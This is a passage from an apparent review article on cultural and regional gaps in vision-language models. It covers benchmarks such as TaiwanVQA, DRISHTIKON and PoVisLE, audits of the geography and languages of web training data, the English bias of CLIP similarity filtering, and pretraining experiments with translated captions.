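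Pranav and colleagues also report that adding "This is a Southeast Asian setting" to the prompt raised scores markedly. Their main example is Ola, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model, whose score on Thailand rose from 0.59 to 0.87. But under their formula, a perfect answer scores only 0.83. Two of GPT-4o's scores with this prompt also exceed that maximum, and its score on Thailand fell from 0.72 to 0.49. The size of any benefit from the prompt is therefore unknown. The ranking of countries without the added sentence is more credible because it is similar across models.

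A model's score for a single place can depend heavily on the test, as it does for Taiwan. In *TaiwanVQA*, Hsieh, Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 photographs that they and their annotators had taken. Each photograph has a recognition question and a reasoning question, both in Chinese. To discourage guessing, the team asked each question four times with the options in different positions and gave credit only if the model was right every time.

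Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% on recognition and 85% on reasoning. GPT-4o scored 87% and 68%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B scored 63% and 40%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 40% on the Taiwanese videos in MINERVA-Cultural, one of its weaker results, so an assessment of how well it understands Taiwan depends on which benchmark is used.

Chinese open-weight models did much better than Llama on Hsieh's test. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 73% overall, and Llama scored 52%. Part of the difference comes from Qwen's ability to read Chinese text. Qwen correctly answered 95% of the recognition questions that required reading Chinese and 79% of the other recognition questions, while Llama scored a little over 60% on both. A model that can read a sign in a photograph can therefore score higher on questions about a place without knowing much about its culture.

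### Indian states

Most global benchmarks give India a single score, which hides differences between its languages and between its states. MINERVA-Cultural used different videos for each of its five Indian languages, so the effect of language could not be separated from that of the videos. *DRISHTIKON* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same questions in 15 languages. It contains 2,126 multiple-choice questions about all 28 states and eight union territories, plus 2,160 harder variants, all translated from English into 14 Indian languages.

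Models did best in English, followed by Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. They did worst in Sindhi, Konkani and Kannada, where accuracy was sometimes more than 40% lower than in English. The questions are the same in each language, so these differences cannot come from the topics, but they could come partly from the translations, which Gemini Pro produced and people checked only in samples. The number of speakers alone does not explain the order, since Kannada has tens of millions.

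Scores were relatively high on questions about Kerala, Gujarat and West Bengal and low on those about Mizoram, Lakshadweep and Dadra and Nagar Haveli. Maji and colleagues take this as a hint of how often each place appears in the training data, but they did not measure that frequency. Language does not explain Mizoram's low score, because the questions about Mizoram and Kerala came in the same 15 languages, which do not include Mizo. The questions about Mizoram may have been harder, but checking this would require scores from local people.

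*IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) also uses Indian states as proxies for cultural groups. Some of its questions contain a false assumption that the model should reject. For example, a question might show a boat race in Kerala and ask which Punjabi harvest festival it belongs to. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 8.5 out of 10 on ordinary short questions in English but 5.8 on those with a false assumption. GPT-4o's average fell from about 8 to 3.0.

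On the false-assumption questions in Indian languages, Gemini's scores ranged from 2.7 in Telugu to 5.7 in Punjabi. GPT-4o did better in Punjabi (4.0) than in English. The pictures for each language come from its own region, so these differences again mix the effects of language and region. Gemini models also drafted the questions, which may have helped Gemini.

Models are much better at recognising that something is Indian than at naming it. *IndiaCultureVL-Bench* tested four small open-weight models on 100 computer-generated pictures. Their average accuracy in naming the country ranged from 84% to 99.9%, but they often failed to name classical instruments such as the veena, the dance form kathak, and even butter chicken. Image generators may exaggerate the features that make a scene look Indian, so accuracy in naming the country would probably be lower on ordinary photographs.

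### Poland and the language of the question

Most global benchmarks place Europe near the top, but scores vary among European countries. In CulturalVQA, GPT-4o scored lower on Germany than on India. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) examine Poland, a less prominent European country, in depth. Their benchmark, PoVisLE, has 2,366 questions in Polish about 1,117 pictures, more than a quarter of them from the annotators' own collections. The questions cover history, art, geography, traditions and the Polish language, and most need several steps of reasoning. For example, one question asks which sport the wife of the man in the picture is known for.

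The best of 16 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, scored 71.5%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 66%, and random guessing would score 17%. The ranking of the companies means little, because Qwen could write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning per question, while the two American models could write only 64. Without extended reasoning, Qwen scored 58%.

PoVisLE scores cannot be compared directly with the 88% to 91% that the best models scored on Europe in CultureVerse. PoVisLE counts a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model chooses it under every rotation of the options, and it rejects a correct open answer with a missing accent or a wrong capital letter. Within PoVisLE, Qwen scored 87% on questions about what is directly visible in a Polish scene, but 75% on culture and tradition and 60% on art and entertainment. Questions about dialects and regional words were the hardest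 for the models overall.

A 2026 model can therefore still miss many things that Poles learn at school or from television. Determining whether models serve Poland worse than France or Kenya would require comparable tests in all three countries.

Kołos and colleagues also translated 465 of the questions into English and German. Qwen3.5-397B scored 75% in Polish and 68% in both translations. The small Qwen3.5-9B rose from 39% in Polish to 47% in English and 45% in German. Weak models probably gained from a language more common in their training, while strong ones could use the details of the Polish wording. GPT-5.4 was an exception, gaining two points in English and losing five in German. Translation also changes some of the questions, since about a fifth of the benchmark is about the Polish language itself.

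These results match those from Africa, where weak models did far better in English and Gemini's results hardly changed with the language. They also explain why prompting in the local language sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In *See It from My Perspective* (2024), prompting in Chinese instead of English did not consistently reduce a Western bias in how models interpreted pictures. Models drew on a culture's associations much more effectively when that culture's language had been common in the language model's pretraining. Pretraining in Chinese also helped with China's neighbours, so pretraining in one language can teach a model about more than one country.

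### Absorption by a better-known neighbour

*When East Asia Loses Its Names*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies the "neighbourhood effect", in which a model describes an artefact from a less represented country as belonging to a similar, better represented one. The researchers collected pictures of cultural artefacts mainly from China, Japan and Korea and analysed the captions models wrote for them.

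The researchers examined which cultural labels the captions contained. Captions often left out the national identity. Some attributed the artefact to a dominant neighbour, and others used a vaguer label such as "Asian", which they call cultural generalization. For a Korean artefact, "Japanese" would be wrong, whereas "Asian" would be correct but too vague to be useful.

The other analysis examines the model's internal processing. A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can compare the probabilities of, for example, "Korean", "Japanese" and "Asian", and trace where in the model they shift relative to each other. Naming a neighbouring culture by mistake was linked to early errors, in the image encoder or in the combined representation of image and text. Answering "Asian" instead of naming a specific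 culture was more often linked to certain late layers of the language model, when the model was uncertain about the culture.

If these links are causal, the two errors need different fixes. Better visual training might stop a model from confusing Korean and Japanese dress. But a model that can tell them apart and still writes "Asian" has a problem in how it puts uncertain evidence into words. The evidence is mostly correlational, so it supports this distinction but does not prove it.

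Dominance does not explain every such error. Jiang and colleagues report that, in the Pothen benchmark of museum objects, one model labeled an American butter dish European, another Japanese and a third Chinese. One of the three, GPT-4.1-mini, also attributed an American celery vase to a Dutch workshop. The United States is hardly underrepresented on the web, so a general shortage of American pictures does not explain these errors. The models went by the objects' style, as in the Polytropos test. Models may misidentify Korean objects that resemble Japanese ones for the same reason, in addition to any shortage of data.

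### Does diversity itself lower scores?

Confusion between neighbours gives some support to the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that Asia's diversity lowers its scores. If diversity only spreads the data more thinly, the cause is still scarce data. Diversity would matter by itself only if a culture with many similar neighbours were harder to learn than an isolated one with the same amount of data. As a simple formula, the score of culture $c$ would be

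$$s_c = f(n_c) - g(m_c)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training pairs about that culture, $m_c$ is the number of similar cultures in the data, $f$ rises with the amount of data, and $g$ is the cost of having neighbours. The diversity hypothesis says that $g$ is large enough to matter.

If $g$ is near zero, a developer could close the gap by collecting as many pictures of Laos as of Italy. If $g$ is large, the model would still do worse on Laos with equal numbers of pictures, and the developer would also need examples that show how Lao, Thai and Cambodian things differ.

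The country-naming test by Kadiyala and colleagues offers a rough measure of $g$. When the wrong options were mostly neighbours instead of random countries, average accuracy fell by 20 points for Western Europe, 17 for South Asia, 14 for Southeast Asia, 12 for East Asia and 11 for Central Africa, but only 7 for North America. North America may do well partly because its countries are harder to confuse with their neighbours, as Liu and colleagues propose. But confusion between neighbours cannot explain why Europe usually scores higher than Asia and Africa, because the drop was largest in Western Europe. The GIMMICK benchmark, which asked models to choose among four countries of the same region, found hardly any difference between regions for large models.

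The results on museum objects support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1-mini did far worse on objects from the Americas than on those from East Asia. Diversity of labels cannot have made the objects from the Americas difficult, because nearly all of them share one label. Jiang and colleagues give ranges of 17% to 33% for the Americas and 71% to 88% for East Asia, so the difference is not due to chance.

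African countries where most people share a language appear at both ends of the Afri-MCQA table. Gemini scored 68% on Somalia, 82% on Rwanda and 88% on Lesotho. It scored between 80% and 83% on the three sets from Nigeria, which has hundreds of languages. If internal diversity lowered scores strongly, Gemini should have scored lower on Nigeria than on Somalia. The comparison is crude, because different people wrote the questions for each country.

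None of these studies separates the effect of diversity from that of scarce data, because none counts the training pairs for each culture. Bagheri Nezhad notes in a review of more than 50 papers that the amount of training data is among the strongest predictors of how well models handle different languages, so any study of diversity has to hold it constant. A study could train several models on the same number of pairs about Korea while varying the number about Japan and China. If Korean scores fell as the neighbours' share grew, the neighbours would have to be the cause, since the amount of data about Korea would not have changed. With fewer resources, a study could count the pairs about each culture in an existing dataset and compare cultures that have equal counts but different numbers of close neighbours.

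## Audits of where the training data come from

Most researchers who blamed training data for a regional gap did not examine the data. Others have audited publicly available datasets to find out where the images come from, which languages the captions are in, and what filtering removes before training.

Older image collections were heavily Western. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) report in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* that 53% of ImageNet's labelled photographs come from the United States and Great Britain. Web collections are harder to check because they can contain billions of image-text pairs and rarely record where a picture was taken. Programs that guess the location from the picture alone are of little help. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) tested two, and the better one named the right country for only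 40% of house pictures and 20% of kitchen pictures.

### Locating pictures by their captions

Basu and colleagues therefore used the place names in captions. They studied three collections with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en, the English part of a cleaned version of the LAION-5B web collection; DataComp1B; and CC12M, which Google gathered with its own crawlers. They chose 20 things found all over the world, such as houses, roads, kitchens, flags and wedding dresses. For each one, they drew up to a million image-caption pairs per collection with the word in the caption. They left out food and festivals because these differ from culture to culture, so the results show where pictures of ordinary scenes come from, but not how many pictures there are of jollof rice or Diwali.

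For example, one caption in the data is "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash first extracts the place name, "Ntinda", or outputs "no" if there is none. A program then looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a gazetteer that lists places with their countries. Finally, Gemini gets the caption again with those matches and names the country, in this case Uganda. The gazetteer helps with obscure places, and the full caption helps with ambiguous words such as "Cambridge", which may be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo", which may be a city or an animal.

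The last step removes pictures that do not show the object, since a caption with the word "house" may belong to a portrait of the family who live there. For each object, crowd workers marked whether it was visible in about 600 pictures, and Basu and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier scored 0.88 on a measure that combines missed pictures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without extra training.

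Errors in assigning captions to countries are too small to explain the differences between continents. In 5,000 randomly chosen web captions that Basu and colleagues had labelled by hand, the method found 93% of the countries mentioned, and 91% of its answers were right. It also found 91% of the countries mentioned in Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan, though such sentences are tidier than alt-text. On a test with place names from all over the world, 97% of the method's answers were right, compared with 24% for matching caption words directly against the gazetteer.

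The picture filter is a more likely source of regional error. It uses CLIP's embeddings, and CLIP recognises many objects less well in African photographs, so the filter may discard too many African kitchens. To guard against this, Basu and colleagues chose training pictures from 17 world regions and four income groups and tested the classifier on countries absent from its training data, none of which was in Africa.

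### The geography of English and other captions

On average across the three English collections (Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M), the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the captions that name an identifiable place. Africa accounts for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The top 15 countries in each collection account for 77% of these captions in Re-LAION2B-en, 74% in DataComp1B and 71% in CC12M. Twelve countries are in the top 15 in all three.

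The table gives each continent's percentage of the located captions. The last four columns come from the non-English part of Re-LAION, whose captions Basu and colleagues machine-translated into English before locating them.

| Continent | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B | CC12M | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
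| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Asia has more than four times as many English captions linked to a location as Africa, but it also has nearly 60% of the world's people, while Africa has almost a fifth. Relative to population, the captions therefore underrepresent Asia almost as badly as Africa.

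Adding a language to a training set improves coverage only of the places where people write in it. South America's share is more than ten times as high in Spanish captions as in English ones, and Hindi captions are almost entirely about Asia. None of the four languages noticeably raises Africa's share, which is unsurprising because few Africans publish in them. The audit did not include French, Arabic, Portuguese or Swahili, which would be a better test.

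The number of captions about a country correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.82 on average for the three collections). In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlations with population (0.26), GDP per person (0.22) and the number of internet users (0.34) are much weaker. If Basu and colleagues computed these figures from raw totals, the United States may account for much of the 0.82, since it has both the largest economy and the most captions. Still, economic size describes the pattern better than the label "Western", because it also fits the many captions about Japan, China and India.

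A country with a long coast should have more pictures of beaches, so unequal numbers are not necessarily a distortion. For eight of the objects, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the captions with its share of the actual objects, using statistics such as the number of households or the length of the road network. They counted a country as overrepresented if its share of the captions was at least 1.5 times its real share, and as underrepresented if it was less than two thirds of it. In Re-LAION2B-en, on average, 34% of countries were underrepresented and 32% were overrepresented. Houses were underrepresented for nearly half of all countries. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

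A large number of pictures can also contain little variety. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of their pairwise similarity matrix divided by $N$. The score ranges from 1, when all the pictures are identical, to $N$, when they are all completely different. The correlation between a country's number of pictures and their variety was only moderate (0.54 in Re-LAION2B-en). Norway has more pictures than Mexico, but they mostly show mountains, scenery and bridges, while the Mexican ones cover a wider range of themes. A model could train on many such pictures of Norway and still learn little about how Norwegians live.

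### Captions that name no place

More than half of the sampled English captions mention no place (55% in Re-LAION2B-en and 58% in both DataComp1B and CC12M). In Re-LAION2B-en, the share with no place name is 13% for islands and 17% for hotels, but 83% for kitchens and 88% for toilets. The audit is therefore most complete for tourist subjects and least complete for home interiors, where Dollar Street showed the widest gaps in accuracy.

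The unlocated pictures may come from different places than the located ones. An American shop that sells to Americans has little reason to mention the United States, whereas a travel photographer in Kenya will probably mention Kenya. If this is typical, the unlocated pictures are American more often than the located ones. But a furniture shop in Lagos may not mention Nigeria either, and no available method can settle the question.

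An unlabelled picture of a Kenyan kitchen can help a model recognise Kenyan stoves, but not learn that the stoves are Kenyan. Multiplying the shares shows that only about 1.7% of all sampled captions in Re-LAION2B-en name a place in Africa. A model trained on the full set has to learn from that small part what a road or a wedding dress looks like in a named African country.

### Counting country names

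A simpler method gives a different ranking of countries. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, searched about 376 million LAION-400M captions for country names and the matching adjectives, such as "France" and "French", without limiting the search to particular objects. They also used a program to detect people in the pictures. The table gives results for seven countries.

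| Country | Captions | Rank | Share of pictures that show a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,779,961 | 1 | 24% |
| France | 1,713,622 | 2 | 27% |
| United States | 1,674,653 | 3 | 36% |
| India | 1,591,710 | 4 | 38% |
| Japan | 1,037,322 | 5 | 33% |
| Germany | 837,709 | 7 | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 662,397 | 11 | 37% |

The United States and the United Kingdom, which lead the audit by Basu and colleagues, rank only third and eleventh here, probably mainly because the search does not match cities or states. A caption about a house in Texas counts for the United States in the gazetteer audit but for no country in this one. Some matches also have little to do with the country. "French doors" would count for France, and if the search ignored capital letters, "china" in the sense of porcelain would count for China. That might help explain why so few of the "Chinese" pictures show a person.

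Both methods show little data for the same places. Girrbach and colleagues also found that Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have few captions relative to their populations. Country names are rare in general, and even China's appears in fewer than one caption in 200.

Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that models name India too often because it has many pictures online. India's high rank supports this, although the six models they tested may not have trained on LAION-400M.

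Girrbach and colleagues also labelled the apparent race or ethnicity of the 200 million people they detected, which requires no place name. Over half were labelled unclear and about 28% White, four times as many as in the next largest group. Appearance is a poor guide to country, so these labels add little evidence about regions.

### Languages in the raw web

English is the most common language for image captions on the web, but it accounts for less than half of them. Three teams using different methods got similar estimates of its share. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, ran a language detector on 100,000 captions from the unfiltered data behind DataComp and found that 35.5% were English. Nguyen and colleagues used a translation model to identify languages in a larger sample from the same source and estimated the share at about a third. In *Scaling Pre-training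 to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported 35.4% for a set of 100 billion image-text pairs, based on the language declared in each web page's code.

Wang and colleagues removed harmful images and personal information from their dataset but did not filter it by language or quality, so it is close to what a crawler finds. The most common languages after English are Japanese (8.8%), Spanish (8.2%) and Russian (7.0%). Seven languages that the team classifies as low-resource, meaning they have little text online, together account for only 0.814%: Hindi (0.267%), Hebrew (0.240%), Bengali (0.113%), Filipino (0.111%), Swahili (0.046%), Telugu (0.036%) and Maori (0.001%).

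Danish, with about six million speakers, has a larger share of pages (0.370%) than Hindi, with several hundred million. If pairs are distributed like pages, the set contains about 60 pairs per Danish speaker and less than one per Hindi speaker. Telugu's 0.036% share would still amount to 36 million of the 100 billion pairs, but a random sample of one billion pairs would contain only about 360,000.

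Declared languages and automatic detection are both sometimes wrong. In a sample of captions published by Nguyen and colleagues, their model classified "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese. Such errors matter little for English, since the three estimates agree closely, but they could easily distort the share of a language like Maori.

Pictures with non-English captions also differ from those with English captions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess from the picture alone whether its caption was in English, and it was right 67% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. Some of the pictures with non-English captions show things that English captions seldom name, such as the *yalı*, a Turkish waterside house, and the *kiji*, the national bird of Japan. Discarding non-English captions therefore also removes some visual content.

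### How similarity filtering works

Before training, developers usually discard most of the raw image-text pairs, with good reason. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of a million popular home pages in which 22% of the images had no alt-text, and 11% of those with alt-text had uninformative words such as "blank".

Similarity filtering automates the selection. If $x$ and $y$ are the embeddings that the filtering model, usually CLIP, gives the image and the caption, the filter keeps the pair when

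$$x\cdot y \ge \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The makers of LAION-400M set the threshold at 0.3, and those of LAION's two-billion-pair English set at 0.28. For DataComp, the threshold is whatever value keeps the top 30% of pairs, which is 0.243 with the larger of two CLIP models and 0.281 with the smaller. Developers choose such values because they give the best scores on standard tests, including ImageNet.

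The filter measures how well CLIP can match a caption to its image, and it favours English because CLIP's text encoder learned from English captions. An accurate Turkish caption for a photo of a *yalı* consists mostly of letter sequences that the encoder has rarely or never seen paired with pictures. Its embedding therefore ends up far from the image's, and the filter rejects the pair.

The same thing can happen to an English caption. If CLIP never learned the word "jebena", a clear photograph of an Ethiopian coffee pot captioned "jebena" will probably get a low score, while the caption "coffee pot" may pass. The filter then removes the pairs that would have taught the next model the word. Hong and colleagues suggest that the CLIP filter may in effect favor pairs that resemble CLIP's own training data. They could not confirm this because OpenAI has never released that data.

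### What the filter removes

Hong and colleagues applied the DataComp filter to 12.8 million raw pairs, of which 3.84 million passed. They compared pass rates, meaning the share of a group's pairs that the filter keeps. English captions had a pass rate of 48%, the highest of any language, against 30% overall. Since English made up 35.5% of the raw captions, the rate for all other languages together must have been about 20%. A group's share after filtering is its share before filtering times its pass rate, divided by the overall pass rate. For English this gives

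$$\frac{35.5\% \times 0.48}{0.30} \approx 57\%$$

so the filter turns a minority of English captions into a majority without any explicit rule about language.

Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, perhaps because they resemble English. Languages with fewer raw captions also tended to have lower pass rates. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification" because the filter makes already scarce groups even scarcer.

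The audit used three rough indicators of geography: the country code in a web address, the location of the server, and the home country of news sites. Western image-text pairs passed the filter more often by all three. The websites with the highest pass rates mostly had Western country codes, and those with the lowest mostly had non-Western ones. American and British news sites passed far more often than those of other countries. Server location is the weakest indicator, because a Kenyan newspaper may well rent server space in Virginia, and most of the data came from servers in the United States.

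Language explains part of this difference. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western sites shrank. Some non-Western countries had high pass rates, but many still had low ones. They warn against concluding that the filter itself rejects particular groups. Sites in some countries may write better alt-text, so their pairs would pass any sensible filter more often.

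The filter showed no simple preference for the West in pictures of people. Among about 5,500 pictures with a single face, it most often rejected those that CLIP's embeddings grouped as Asian, followed by White, Latino and Black. These labels are rough guesses based on appearance and don't show which country a picture came from, but a filter that simply preferred Western-looking pictures would probably not reject White faces more often than Latino and Black ones.

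Nguyen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of language. They translated all 128 million captions in a DataComp sample into English and compared the results of filtering the sample before and after translation. Their filter, a similarity model trained on different data from OpenAI's CLIP, kept the top 20% of pairs. The table gives the numbers in millions. The pass rates assume a pool of 40 million English captions, inferred from the sizes of their English-only subsets.

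| | English kept | Other languages kept | English pass rate | Other languages' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 14.9 | 10.7 | 37% | 12% |
| All captions translated into English | 11.0 | 14.6 | 28% | 17% |

English pairs were about three times as likely to pass as the others with the original captions, and about 1.7 times as likely after translation. The pictures were the same both times, so the language of the captions accounts for a large part of the filter's bias towards English. The remaining difference could come from poor translations, poorer captions or pictures that the filter does not recognise. Translation quality varied between languages. When Nguyen and colleagues translated captions into English and back, Bengali captions kept most of their meaning (0.88 on a scale where 1 is identical), but Marathi captions kept little (0.27).

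Only two thirds of the selected pictures were the same with and without translation. About eight million image-text pairs with non-English captions ranked in the top 20% once translated, but the ordinary filter had discarded them. More of these captions were in European languages than in African ones, so translation does little to make up for the shortage of African data. Models trained on the translated selection nevertheless improved on photographs from every region.

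### Concept frequency and accuracy

A shortage of data matters only if models do worse on what is scarce. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, scenes and actions from 27 standard test sets. They counted how often each concept occurs in five collections of between 3 million and 400 million image-caption pairs. One program searched the captions for the concept's words, another detected the concept in the images, and a pair counted only if both found it. They required both because captions often mention things the image does not show and omit things it does.

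They then compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same collections, including ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}(n) \approx a + b\log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs with the concept, and $b$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in $n$ adds. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 therefore helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The pattern held for different model designs, tasks and ways of counting.

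If the same formula applied to regions, it would have an uncomfortable consequence. The expected gap between two regions with $n_1$ and $n_2$ pairs is

$$b\log_{10}\frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

which depends only on the ratio. Ten times as much data with the same mix would leave the gap where it was, at least until accuracy on the richer region approached its ceiling. In Re-LAION2B-en, North America has about 11.6 times as many located captions as Africa. If a tenfold increase added ten points, the expected gap would be about 10.6 points, and halving it would take 3.4 times as many African pairs. The ten points are invented for the example, and nobody has fitted this formula to regions.

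The distribution of concepts was also similar across the five collections, although their makers gathered and cleaned them differently. Basu and colleagues found the same for countries, so switching from one English web collection to another is unlikely to change much.

The study by Udandarao and colleagues is only indirectly about culture. Its test sets include the Country211 photographs and a collection of pictures of dishes, but most of the concepts are things like goldfish and abbeys. The researchers pooled the results and averaged them over groups of concepts with similar counts. This makes the trend easy to see but hides how far individual concepts depart from it, so the formula may predict poorly for any one dish or festival. The counting method also suits common nouns better than names. It splits a concept of several words and accepts those words anywhere in the caption, so "butter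 chicken" would match a caption about chicken fried in butter.

Girrbach and colleagues later compared how often women appear in LAION-400M pictures matching 2,261 social roles, such as "sailor", with how strongly CLIP associates each role with women. These frequencies predicted between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the pictures used to test the model. The researchers could not establish the same for race or ethnicity because too few captions combined these roles with people who were not White.

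None of these correlations proves that scarcity causes low accuracy, because rare concepts differ from common ones in other ways. Many rare concepts in standard tests are bird species or aircraft models, which look alike and would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that common concepts do better only because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test sets and trained a new model, and its accuracy still rose with frequency. The trend also appeared in a model trained entirely on artificial images and captions. These results make a causal link more plausible, but neither experiment varied the number of pairs for one concept while keeping everything else the same.

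The effect of image counts is even harder to isolate for countries. A country with few pictures online is often poor, and models do worse on photographs from poor homes, as tests on Dollar Street showed. Its websites may have worse alt-text, the text encoder may not handle its language, and a chatbot's language model has probably been trained on less text about it. Each of these could lower a model's score and tends to accompany a low count, so researchers have to train models on deliberately altered data to separate their effects from that of the count.

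The audits also cover only public collections, with captions mostly from before 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the training data of their newest models. These data may include licensed pictures, videos and captions written by other models, but they probably resemble the public collections to some extent. On a test of rare concepts built by Udandarao and colleagues, models trained on private data from OpenAI and Google did much worse than on ordinary tests, as did models trained on public data. However, those were contrastive models from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders do not know how many of the pictures used to train the chatbots of 2026 come from Africa, or how the developers filtered them.

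## Experiments that change the pretraining data

In four studies, researchers trained contrastive models from scratch on deliberately altered web data. This is the most direct test so far of whether web data causes the regional disparities, which audits like that of Basu and colleagues can only suggest. When two models share a design and a training budget, any difference between them comes from the data or from chance. The researchers changed the languages, the filtering or the amount of data, but none of them set the number of pictures from each country, so their experiments test the role of regions only indirectly.

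### Training with and without English-only filtering

Pouget and colleagues trained small SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, a private Google collection of web image-text pairs. The English version contains only pairs with English captions. The multilingual version contains pairs in all languages, with little filtering. The translated version is the multilingual version with its non-English captions machine-translated into English. The English and translated models were both trained only on English text, so a difference between them comes from the additional pictures and what their captions describe, not from exposure to other languages.

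Every model trained on 10 billion pairs, counting repeats, so all of them used the same amount of computing. The team trained three models on each version, from different random starting points, to measure the effect of chance. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test | English | Multilingual | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
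| GeoDE objects | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Country of a Dollar Street photograph | 24.4 | 30.1 | 29.2 |
| ImageNet objects | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding a picture's caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

MaRVL is a set of concepts and pictures chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. COCO is a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs and, like ImageNet, is mostly Western. All differences between the English and translated models in the table are statistically significant.

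English-only filtering therefore does measurable harm, but the amount depends heavily on the test. The translated model gained 5.6 points on landmarks and 13.3 on identifying the country of GeoDE photographs, but only 1.0 to 1.7 points on household objects and concepts. It lost 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.3 on COCO.

The country test is a form of geo-localization and uses only the image encoder. Pouget and colleagues took the embeddings of up to 25 photographs per country and fitted a simple classifier to them, which has an exact solution:

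$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the embedding of one photograph. The same row of $Y$ has a 1 for that photograph's country and a 0 for every other country. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights $W$ small so that the classifier does not overfit the few examples. For a new photograph with embedding $x$, the classifier predicts the country with the largest value in $xW$.

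The text encoder plays no part in this test, so the image encoder itself must hold less information about places after English-only training. The image encoder therefore probably causes at least some errors like the English model's labelling of the Milad Tower as the CN Tower. The text encoder matters too, because the translated model did 3.3 points better than the multilingual one on landmarks, where the labels are English names, but no better on countries.

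On Dollar Street, the English model recognised 29.9% of the objects in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those in homes with more than $1,998. Undoing the language filter with translated data shrank this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points, or by about a sixth. The rest of the gap must have other causes, which may include the data that remained, the poor fit of labels, and the dark or cluttered pictures described earlier.

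Compared with the English model, the translated model did better on Dollar Street photographs from Africa and South America but worse on those from North America and Europe. On MaRVL, it improved for Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese but not for Tamil or Swahili. Lifting the filter can only restore data that it had removed, and the web contains very little Swahili.

A standard multilingual test would have missed these differences. Crossmodal-3600 has 3,600 pictures from places where people speak 36 different languages, with captions in each language. The three kinds of model did not differ significantly on its English and English-translated captions. Pouget and colleagues found that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western pictures. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

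### Why the order of training matters

Pouget and colleagues also looked for a way to keep the gains without the loss on ImageNet. They trained some models on one dataset and then the other, and trained others on a mixture throughout. Every model trained for about 610,000 steps. The table compares their accuracy on landmarks and on ImageNet.

| Share of training on English data | Landmarks, English first | Landmarks, English last | Landmarks, mixed | ImageNet, English first | ImageNet, English last | ImageNet, mixed |
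|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sixths | 46.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Half | 48.3 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| One sixth | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.7 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 68.9 |

The data used last in training largely determine the result. Models that finished on English data scored at least 70.3% on ImageNet, as high as a model trained only on English, even when five sixths of their training had used the translated data. Models that finished on translated data scored about 68%, however long they had trained on English first.

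This likely happens because each training step adjusts the model to fit the current batch. Once training no longer includes pairs from the non-English web, nothing reinforces the names that occur only there, and later steps partly overwrite them. A model that starts on translated data and finishes on English data therefore still keeps one or two points of its advantage on landmarks, without losing accuracy on ImageNet.

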